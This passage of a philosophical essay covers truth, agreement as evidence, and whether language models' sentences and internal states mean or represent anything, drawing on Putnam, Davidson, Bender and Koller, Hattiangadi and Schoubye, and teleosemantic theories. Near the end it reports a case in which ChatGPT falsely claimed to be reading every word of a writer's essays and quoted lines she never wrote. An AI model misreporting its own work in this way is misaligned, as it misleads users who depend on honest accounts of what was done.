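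Hilary Putnam replied in 1981 that this description can't be right for brains that have always been in vats. He held that a word's reference depends on what has caused people to use it. A lifelong vat brain has never had contact with trees, so its word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, and it isn't saying anything false about them. Its word "vat" doesn't refer to vats either, so it can't truly think "I am a brain in a vat". Many philosophers objected that if Putnam were right, we couldn't know what our own words mean without first knowing what had caused us to use them. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that this doesn't follow.

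Even if Putnam's reply works, people can still all agree on something false. Suppose the scientist put everybody in vats last night. Their word "tree" still refers to the trees they grew up with, so when they all agree this morning that there is a tree in front of them, they are all wrong.

### Why agreement is still evidence

Agreement can still be very strong evidence, as the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each witness has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the number of witnesses grows. Similarly, a coin biased towards heads will almost certainly land heads more often than tails in a long enough series of tosses.

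With 11 witnesses who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) of C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k witnesses out of 11. With 101 such witnesses, the chance is about 98%. The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are usually wrong. If each of the 11 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more witnesses makes it worse.

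Independence matters just as much. If ten of the 11 copy the remaining one, the majority is right only as often as that one person, 60% of the time. Even five copyists are enough for this, because they and the person they copy make up a majority of six. The passengers in the station didn't copy one another, but they all read the same clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that people who have no influence on one another may still share evidence, concepts or methods, which makes them likely to be wrong together.

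An invented example shows how much common causes can matter. Suppose that on 80% of questions the available evidence is good, and each witness is right 70% of the time. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each witness is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each witness is still right 60% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The majority of eleven witnesses is right about 74% of the time, which is hardly any worse than before. But the majority of a million witnesses would be right no more than 80% of the time, because it would almost certainly be wrong whenever the evidence was misleading.

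Text on the web probably has both problems, because many pages repeat other pages and many writers rely on the same few sources. A claim that appears 10,000 times may come from only two or three independent witnesses. Even so, people are usually right about what they can see for themselves, and many report on it separately. On such subjects, a system that agrees with shared experience will rarely be wrong.

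Condorcet's theorem also assumes that one answer is correct regardless of how people vote, and this is the answer each witness gets right 60% of the time. If "true" just meant "accepted by the majority", the majority would always be right, and its size and independence wouldn't matter. So anyone who offers agreement as evidence of truth is treating agreement and truth as different things.

### Philosophers who deny the gap or narrow it

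Some philosophers think the gap is smaller than these cases suggest, or that there is none. They point out that if a claim has passed every test anyone could ever devise, it is hard to see what asking whether it is *really* true would add. Peirce thought that people who use "truth" to mean something that can't be defined in terms of doubt and belief are talking about entities "of whose existence you can know nothing".

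Richard Rorty came closest to equating truth with actual agreement. In 1979 he described truth as whatever our peers will normally "let us get away with saying". But our peers may let us get away with a falsehood, as the physicists of 1880 did. Rorty later admitted that the phrase was provocative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he also recognised a cautionary use of "true", as when someone says that a claim is justified but might not be true. He said this use only expresses "the banal thought that we might be wrong", but it is hard to see how we could be wrong about a claim our peers accept unless truth can differ from what they accept.

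William James, Peirce's contemporary, connected truth with what works. He called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", and said that an idea *becomes* true when experience verifies it. On this view, shared experience helps to make a claim true, as well as giving evidence for it. Bertrand Russell and Arthur Lovejoy objected that false beliefs can be useful and true ones useless. A walker who wrongly believes that the ice on a lake is thin will stay off it and come to no harm, but his belief is still false. James replied that he meant what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole", though he didn't specify how long that is. Sympathetic readers think he was explaining why we value true beliefs, and his account is much more plausible when read that way.

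Peirce's own definition was more demanding. The truth, he wrote in 1878, is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By 1908 he was insisting that if truth is a kind of satisfaction, it is the satisfaction people would find if they pushed inquiry as far as it could go, not "any actual satisfaction". Peirce could therefore say that the physicists of 1880 were wrong about the aether, because their belief didn't survive further investigation. His theory has more trouble with Austen's sentences, because if every trace of that day's work has gone, inquiry will never settle on a number. Cheryl Misak, who defends a version of Peirce's view, says that a true belief is one that would withstand doubt if we inquired as far as we fruitfully could. Her version drops the word "fated", but it still can't settle questions whose evidence is lost. She offers it as an account of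 how truth functions in inquiry, not as a definition, and perhaps a few lost facts aren't a serious problem for an account of that kind.

The logical positivists, philosophers active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, tried to close the gap by limiting what can be meaningful. According to their verification principle, a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would show it to be true or false. This offers an attractive answer to the puzzle about Newton's universe. No observation could distinguish rest from steady drift, so "the universe is at rest" and "the universe is drifting" don't describe two different situations, and no truth is hidden from us. But the principle seems to be meaningless by its own standard, since no observation would verify it. It is also too strict, because no finite number of observations can verify a law about all copper or all stars. Positivists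 weakened it to require only that some observation count for or against a statement, but they struggled to state this version in a way that excluded nonsense. The principle concerned what people *could* observe, and gave no special authority to what they had already observed and written down.

(Van Fraassen, though also an empiricist, rejected this theory of meaning. He took claims about electrons literally, as true or false, and that is why empirical adequacy and truth remain different for him.)

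In 1981 Putnam proposed, much as Peirce had, that truth is what people would be justified in believing under ideal conditions. This makes truth "independent of justification here and now, but not independent of all justification". He pointed out that "the earth is flat" was probably reasonable to believe 3,000 years ago but wasn't true then, because the earth hasn't changed its shape. So truth can't be what people are justified in believing at the time. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal. If they are whatever would lead us to the truth, the definition is circular. If we pick them out by our present theories, truth depends on those theories, which may be wrong. Picking them out from a standpoint beyond all theories would require the God's-eye view that the proposal was meant to avoid. In the mid-1990s Putnam gave up the proposal and came to accept that true statements about the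 observable world correspond to how things are.

Peirce, the positivists and Putnam all appeal to an agreement or a test that goes beyond anything people have achieved. A system that learns from text has only a record of what people had observed and accepted up to a certain date, including the mistakes they hadn't yet found. Even if Peirce was right about what truth is, a system that matched this record perfectly would match what people accepted at one stage of inquiry rather than what they would agree on at its end.

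Donald Davidson's argument concerns the beliefs people actually have. Suppose an interpreter meets a stranger whose language nobody has ever translated. The interpreter can observe only which sentences the stranger accepts and what is happening at the time. If she accepts "Es regnet" when it rains and rejects it when it doesn't, the interpreter will naturally conclude that it means "It is raining". But to conclude this, the interpreter has to assume that she is usually right about the weather. An interpreter who thought she was nearly always wrong would have no reason to think her sentence was about rain. Davidson concluded that beliefs get their content from what typically causes them, at least in the simplest cases, so nobody's beliefs could be mostly false.

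The interpreter and the stranger could, one might object, share the same errors. Davidson answered by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world. She would have to use the same method and would also find the stranger mostly right. Since this interpreter makes no mistakes, the stranger would in fact be mostly right. Critics reply that even if such an interpreter is possible, it doesn't follow that anyone's actual beliefs would pass the test. They also say that what an interpreter has to assume to get started may not be true of the person being interpreted. And the people whom the scientist put in vats last night seem to be a counterexample, at least for their beliefs about their present surroundings.

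The media theorist M. Beatrice Fazi argues that a language model has no access to the outside world and so builds a self-contained one of its own. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, questions this using Davidson's argument against the idea of separate conceptual worlds. He suggests that a model's words are about the same world we talk about, even if they refer to it imperfectly. If so, the model can be wrong about our world, which it couldn't be if its words were only about a world of its own.

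Even if we accept Davidson's conclusion in full, we learn only that most beliefs are true, not which ones. Common belief in the thousand-claim example easily satisfies that conclusion, with 940 claims right and 60 wrong. His argument best supports simple beliefs about things people can see, such as rain. It gives much less support to beliefs reached by a long chain of inference, such as physicists' belief in the aether.

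## Whether a model's sentences say anything that could be true or false

Denson suggests that a language model's words are about the same world as our words, but some philosophers and linguists think a model's words aren't about anything. On their view, when a chatbot outputs "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it produces a string of characters that looks like an English sentence but has no truth condition, so it is neither true nor false.

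### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition the learner finds is made of other Chinese words, which are themselves defined in Chinese. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) says the learner will eventually return to words already looked up, "never having learned a meaning at all". So some words must get their meaning in another way, probably through seeing and handling things, and definitions can then supply the rest.

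Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the meaning of a computer's symbols could belong to the computer itself rather than being merely "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that he was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and hoped to solve the problem by combining them with neural networks. A language model is a neural network, but if it learns only from text, it seems no better off than the person with the dictionary.

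Harnad's thought experiment about learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary is about what the learner can understand. The dictionary itself contains thousands of true statements, and its sentences have truth conditions because Chinese speakers wrote them. So a sentence can be true or false even if the thing that stores it has no grounding in Harnad's sense. It is harder to explain how a language model's sentences could have truth conditions, because often nobody wrote them.

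Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a similar case with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is brilliant at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies very well. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk smoothly. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. A accepts this as a comment on her catapult, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

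Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment has encountered only the forms. They conclude that nothing could learn what words mean from the forms alone, and that we can know this without testing any particular system.

The bear example has not held up as a prediction about performance. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, since the web contains far more about them than two islanders would ever mention. But the argument doesn't depend on the octopus failing, because even if all its replies had been perfect, it would still have encountered only linguistic forms. The argument rests mainly on its definition of meaning, and its conclusion is about what a system can learn. It doesn't follow that the system's output has no meaning, because people often pass on meaningful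 words that they don't understand.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue directly about the output. Their argument has two premises:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.

Therefore the outputs of language models are meaningless.

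To support the claim that meaning needs intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a bat (the animal), and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a sports bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes that she means the sports kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though all her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

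They argue that even words that seem unambiguous need something about the speaker to fix their meaning, because sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and the conventions that give them meaning are arbitrary. A boot is footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. Any string of characters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect it with one of them. An intention isn't sufficient, since nobody can make a word mean whatever they like, but they think it is necessary. The intention needn't be conscious. Sita has it if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

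They give several reasons for denying that models have even these modest intentions. Before a model processes any text, a program cuts it into tokens, using divisions designed for efficiency rather than meaning, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Developers can train the same sort of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the network marks its numbers as standing for language. Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers facts about trains and stations and puts them into words. A model asked the same question, they say, has no memories of either place and only calculates which tokens are likely to follow.

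The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. The number is the same whenever the word enters the network, but each layer then adjusts the word's vector, the list of numbers that encodes it, to suit the words around it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how this works for "racket". Training pushes the vectors for some occurrences in a direction that helps predict "tennis" and "serve", and others in a direction that helps predict "din" and "banging". They cite strong evidence that trained models do separate word senses like this. So the network's internal states usually differ between the two senses of "bat". That difference isn't yet an intention, and it doesn't settle whether the states represent bats or only the words that tend to appear near "bat". But Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from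 an internal representation to behaviour, and a model may be closer to having one than they allow.

### Saying what one didn't intend to say

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the output is meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent on a par with humans, reject the claim that chatbots lack such intentions. Stone and Stojnić think meaningful output doesn't require communicative intentions, even when people produce it.

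Their evidence comes from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but she says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" and loses the point. She didn't intend to say anything about rats, yet her sentence is about rats, and it is false. In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

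One explanation fits both these cases and Sita's bat, though they seem to conflict. Stone and Stojnić hold that the word a person utters depends on which entry speech production selected from their mental vocabulary. For the contestant, it selected "rats". For Sita, it presumably selected the word for the animal, and that alone would make her sentence false. On this account, a model utters English words if it selects them by a comparable process from items acquired from earlier uses. A language model does this, unlike waves that leave letters in the sand.

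Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a person who makes a slip is still trying to speak English. The slips show that a speaker can utter a meaningful word without intending that word, but not that something with no intentions at all could do so. Stone and Stojnić's best reply is an analogy with chess. A chess program has no intention of following the rules, but its moves are still moves in chess because its designers built it to conform to them.

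Pronouns are harder. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that only the speaker's intention can settle it, so nothing settles it if a model outputs these sentences. Stone and Stojnić think conventional rules settle more than people realise. They take an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although it would make much more sense for "her" to mean Thatcher. A rule that matches the pronoun to the name in the same position in the first clause seems to override the sensible reading. It isn't clear that rules like this can settle every case. But even if they can't, it follows only that some of a model's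 sentences leave open who a pronoun refers to, which doesn't affect sentences without pronouns, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

### How meaningless output could still be informative

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They adapt an example from Putnam, similar to the pebbles that spelled out a sentence, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita will read it automatically and think of either the animal or the sports bat. She is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she finds there *ersatz meaning*.

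The same pretence is often useful with a chatbot. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. But the reader assumes that the answer is relevant and picks the animal, because the sentence would be obviously false about sports equipment, and so ends up with a true belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that this can't be knowledge from testimony, because nobody has testified to anything, and they leave open what kind of knowledge it is.

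If a language model's sentences say nothing that could be true or false, then none of them is strictly true, and the argument that a world model grounds their truth fails at its first premise. But we could still ask whether the output is true when we read it as English, and why it so often is, and nearly everything that matters to a user would depend on the answer.

### Borrowed words

Many philosophers think that a word can refer to a thing regardless of what its user knows. According to Saul Kripke, a name refers through a causal chain. Somebody names a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and so on down to the present. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about "water". He imagined a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call water.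 But our word refers to H2O and theirs to XYZ, because those are the liquids the two communities have been dealing with.

In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this to language models, whose training text contains words with histories of use, not bare shapes. In one of their examples, Luke reads an article consisting of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. Gödel proved this, so what Luke says is false, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke knows nothing else about him. Another of their characters, Izzy, knows the world only through a text screen. If Izzy's words can refer to things beyond the screen, then referring to something doesn't require having perceived it.

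The Izzy example is a good reply to the octopus example but a weaker one to Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Izzy is a person and presumably intends to use words as other people do, so the example removes perception but not these intentions. Kripke thought that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Without this requirement, someone who named a pet aardvark "Napoleon" would still be talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see no clear argument that models can't.

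Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that without intentions a word's history doesn't determine what it refers to. The history of "water" explains why it refers to H2O and not XYZ, because there was no XYZ here. But wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't help much, because they use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment. This is a real gap in the theory, but it affects people's words too. Whatever makes "water" mean water when people use it, a model might inherit that meaning without having to establish it again. Ostertag agrees that this could happen in principle if models had the right intentions, or if borrowing a word didn't require deferring to anyone, but he doubts that either condition holds.

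Others argue that borrowing doesn't require an intention, and Millière and Buckner summarise two such proposals from 2025. Koch says that Kripke required the intention in order to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that a model's design already does this, because training makes the model reproduce earlier patterns of use. Pepp goes further and says that mechanical repetition can pass reference on, citing involuntary uses of names and children's use of them. Koch's proposal seems to deal with the aardvark correctly, because its owner broke with the earlier use of "Napoleon", unlike a model that continues it.

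Cappelen and Dever suggested a cruder version of the causal theory in 2021, on which a name refers to the main source of the information that the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are named Muhammad. If most of the training text containing that name is about a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer instead of the customer. A better version would trace this particular use of the name back to the customer's message or file.

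### Sentences nobody wrote, and names nobody gave

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a library or a photocopier. A photocopier intends nothing, but its copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it gets its meaning from Carson's text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the copy is meaningful, but only because the copier preserves what she wrote. A photograph of the ant's trail means no more than the trail does, and a very careless handwritten copy of the book might not keep her meaning. Language models mostly don't copy, so Lederman and Mahowald add that models are causally sensitive to whether a string is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of the language.

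Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that produces exactly the same texts as ours, but whose words have wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same parameters and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistics that happen to correlate with intelligibility. But their case closely resembles Putnam's two planets, where speakers have the same beliefs but their words have different meanings. Anyone persuaded by Putnam will say that the model trained on our texts outputs English and the other outputs the other community's language. The thought experiment shows that a model's parameters don't determine what its words mean, but on Putnam's view the contents of a person's head don't determine what that person's words mean either.

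Newly coined names are a harder problem for derivative meaning, as Lederman and Mahowald themselves point out. They had GPT-4 rename a real historical figure and describe him under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description seems to be about Robespierre, but nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that GPT-4 intended to refer to him, relying on the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

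Stone and Stojnić disagree. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and has Paul Barras in mind, but gets the history wrong and describes Robespierre. They think the friend's text is still about Robespierre. Perhaps it is, but if a new name referred to whoever fitted the description, a mistake could change whom the name refers to, when we would expect it to make the sentence false. Stone and Stojnić also give weight to the circumstances in which someone introduces the name. In any case, a problem with invented names doesn't affect sentences that use only names already in use.

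Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks the debate has relied on the wrong kind of theory. Philosophers have asked whether models meet the conditions for having meaningful *mental* states, when the question is about language, which depends on a system that already exists. Grindrod uses Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers have direct dealings with the thing and keep the community's information about it up to date. Consumers rely on that information. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we all refer to him successfully. A language model is only ever a consumer, of every name it uses. (Evans thought that even consumers must intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this condition.)

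The second theory Grindrod uses is Ruth Millikan's. On this theory, people keep reproducing a form of words because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Statements survive because they give hearers beliefs, and they do this by corresponding to possible states of affairs, which gives them truth conditions. A particular use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why it occurred. That rules out the ant, as well as a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before. Grindrod thinks large language models do meet the condition, because their training has picked up the factors that lead people to use a word. Oddly, the same sentence could then be meaningful from a large model and meaningless from a very simple one, and it is hard to say where in between meaning begins.

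### Meaning as a role among other words

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill gave reference a much smaller part in meaning. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although the first refers to no clear object and the second to none at all. They think such concepts get their meaning from their roles, which are their relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. The theory works best for logical words. To mean *and* by "and", it may be enough to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and either one from "A and B".

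Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that many things have the same structure as "and", including an electronic component called an AND gate:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ones and zeros in the table could stand for high and low voltage, or for bright and dim. We can extend this point to truth and falsity. The table gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, it defines "and". If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the same table defines "or", because the output is false only when both inputs are false. So the pattern alone doesn't determine the truth conditions. A defender could say that a sentence counts as true for the system when the system accepts it, but that assumes that the system accepts things, which is part of what the sceptics deny.

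Millière and Buckner mention this difficulty about truth conditions and some others. If a concept's meaning depends on its whole network of relations, a change to any part of the network threatens to change every meaning in it. Ned Block, who developed the theory, also counted links to perception and action as part of a concept's role, and a text-only model has no straightforward equivalent. It is hard to see how roles could connect "Canberra" to one particular city without help from something outside the network, though they may well be important for understanding a word.

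### Using what people have already grounded

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that models don't solve Harnad's problem but get round it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. Each way yields a set of propositions, and each proposition is itself a set of possible worlds, the ones in which it is true. For a person in situation *h*, the model's answer is sound if

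P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*).

Everything a person could take from the model's output must be something an ideally careful reader could have taken from the texts. Anything else is a hallucination. People can also learn from direct experience of the world, which the model doesn't have.

A person interprets the output on both routes, so this account works whether the output has a meaning of its own or only an ersatz one. But Floridi and his colleagues acknowledge that a sound answer is false if the texts support a falsehood, and that a hallucination can be true by accident. For example, an answer in 1880 that light travels through the aether would have been sound but false.

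For ordinary sentences made of established words, the case that a model's output has truth conditions seems the stronger one. The words have long histories, models continue those histories, and the slips of the tongue make it doubtful that each sentence needs its own intention. Stone and Stojnić stress that calling a chatbot's output meaningful does not mean endorsing it. They give the example of the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was reading them, it answered that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. That answer could be false only if it meant something.

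## What makes an internal state represent a fact

ChatGPT's answer that it was reading "every word" could be false because English words have meanings. The activations that produced the answer aren't in any language, and a researcher labeling a pattern of numbers "Canberra" doesn't make it about Canberra. If an activation can also be right or wrong about something, it must get its subject matter in some other way. The argument's second premise, that the network has internal states that represent the world, is true only if activations can do this.

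The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts thoughts with the sign "%", which means *percent* because people have agreed that it does. People could think about percentages before they had any such agreement, so their thoughts must get their meaning from something else. According to most of the theories that philosophers have applied to language models, internal states get their meaning from their physical relations to the world.

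### Information and use

Smoke carries information about fire, and the rings of a tree stump carry information about the tree's age. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state *s* carries the information that *p* exactly when

P(*p* | *s*) = 1,

provided that certain background conditions hold. Twelve rings guarantee that the tree lived for twelve years only if no season was so harsh that it failed to add a ring.

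In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) connect this idea with probes. If a probe can detect from a network's activations alone whether a picture shows a cat, the activations carry information about the cat. Real probes make some mistakes, so they fit better with looser definitions, which only require the state to make *p* more probable.

An internal state must do more than carry information about a fact to represent it. Every effect carries information about its cause, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, so if information were enough, a puddle would represent the rain. Like most philosophers in this field, they add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet this condition, because other parts of the brain use their signals to find food.

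A probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe extracts, partly because a powerful probe might compute that information itself. Suppose a network's activations only preserve the words "the city where Australia's parliament meets". A probe that had learned some geography during its own training could still output Canberra's latitude. Researchers therefore also need interventions to test whether the network uses the information.

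### The frog and the bee

Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires when something small and dark flies past, and the firing makes the frog snap at it. Over a summer the cell fires 100 times, at 95 flies and 5 bees. It seems natural to say that the cell represents flies and that the frog made 5 mistakes.

Dretske's condition doesn't support this. When the cell fires, the probability of a fly is only 0.95, but the probability of a fly or a bee is 1. The firing therefore carries the information that there is a fly or a bee, but not that there is a fly. If the cell represents whatever it carries information about, it represents "fly or bee" and was right all 100 times. If it also fires at a thrown pebble, it represents "fly, bee or pebble". Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984.

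A theory of representation must allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If the state that the paper triggers represents only cats, this has to count as a mistake. Truth also requires the possibility of error, because calling a state true means that the world meets its condition, which is uninformative if the condition expands to include whatever happens. If the state in a language model that normally goes with Canberra also becomes active in some prompts about Sydney, a pure information theory would say that it represents "Canberra or Sydney", and the model would never be wrong.

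Philosophers have tried to repair the theory without giving up correlation. Dretske suggested that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the time the animal had learned to use it. If only flies had come past by then, firing at a later bee is a mistake. Fodor objected that if a bee had come past during the learning period, it would have triggered the cell too. Dennis Stampe proposed counting only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. But even in good light, the image of the fly on the frog's retina causes the firing just as much as the fly does, and it isn't clear why the cell should keep the same meaning after dark.

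A simpler repair is to weaken the condition. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that error is possible if content requires only a positive correlation. If flies are in view 10% of the time overall but 95% of the time when the cell fires, the cell can represent flies and still fire mistakenly at a bee. This removes the paradox, but the firing is also positively correlated with "fly or bee", so something else has to determine which of the two the cell represents. They appeal to natural selection for this.

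A frog's cell that responds to flies also responds to their images on the retina, so it could represent either. This problem is much worse for language models. Only light and an eye come between the fly and the cell, but a network's activations are connected to the city of Canberra through people who know about the city, their beliefs about it, what they write, and the tokens a program makes from their writing. A state that correlates with any one of these will usually correlate with all the others. So even a perfect correlation between activations and facts about Canberra would leave open whether the activations represent the city, people's beliefs about it, or the word "Canberra".

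### What selection adds

On the most popular theory of biological function, the heart's function is to pump blood, rather than to make a thumping noise, because we have hearts today because pumping helped our ancestors survive. A damaged heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantic theories explain error in the same way, by saying that a state can have the function of carrying some information and fail to carry it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* presents this as a neat solution to the puzzle about Dretske's condition.

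The cell's firing helped the frog's ancestors because it carried information about flies, which they then ate. So the cell represents flies, and firing at bees is a mistake. How often the cell is right no longer matters much. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal may do best with an alarm that often sounds when there is no predator, since missing a real one could be fatal. Such an alarm could be wrong nine times out of ten and still represent predators.

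But the flies that the toad's ancestors ate were both food and small, dark, moving things. Karen Neander thinks that a toad's cells represent small, dark, moving things. If so, a toad that responds to a bee isn't making a mistake. So selection explains how error is possible, but it doesn't always settle what counts as an error. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a language model's states may represent features of the world that don't match any human concept, because its history is so unlike ours.

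Language models didn't evolve, but most of these theories allow learning to play the same role as evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits Nicholas Shea's theory with relaxing the evolutionary requirement. Training keeps the settings that reduce a network's errors and changes the others. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the settings in the direction that lowers the loss. They think this difference doesn't matter because both processes provide a standard of success and failure, which seems right.

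Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to be exactly those of a finished chatbot. It would give the same answers as the chatbot, but they accept the strange consequence that its states would represent nothing, because it has no history to give them functions. They add that even a little further training would begin to give them functions.

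*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids this consequence by basing the functions of a system's parts on what people design, deploy or use the system to do. They needn't know how the parts work. Roman builders did not know that minerals in their concrete formed plates that resist cracking in seawater, but forming those plates was still the minerals' function, because it contributed to what the builders wanted. Likewise, a state in a chatbot could have the function of carrying information about Canberra because that is how it helps the chatbot answer questions, regardless of what its training rewarded.

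This fits the way researchers talk about the chatbots they study, and it allows for internal states that are wrong. But it helps less with the argument about truth. If someone used the Swamp LLM to answer questions, its states would be supposed to be accurate, but they would be accurate only by luck, because only a history of learning could explain their accuracy.

### What training selects for

Whether an internal state represents a fact then depends on what training rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and that success at this depends only on text. They argue that it can also have functions that concern the world, and that post-training is the clearest source of them.

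In their simplified example, judges rank answers only by accuracy. The internal states that survive this training do so because they carry information about the world that helps the network produce accurate answers, and this gives them the function of carrying it. A model that still sometimes makes things up would be misrepresenting the world rather than failing to represent it. Grindrod also finds functions directed at things in the world hard to identify in pretraining, and easier to identify when developers fine-tune a model on answers labelled as true.

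*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the same theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the human beliefs that texts and annotators' labels express. On this view, neither pretraining nor fine-tuning makes the states represent the world.

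The claim about pretraining has some independent support. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, analyses an algorithm that turns words into vectors and concludes that the vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees that the probability of words given earlier words drives learning in pretraining. But Williams sides with Coelho Mollo and Millière about post-training, since this stage tends to remove inappropriate answers on the basis of their meaning.

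Suppose the judges in post-training compare answers to 100 questions and share a false belief about five of them. They reward the answer they believe each time, so their rewards match their beliefs on all 100 questions but match the facts on only 95. If a state represents whatever explains why it survived training, the judges' beliefs seem a better candidate than the facts for what it represents.

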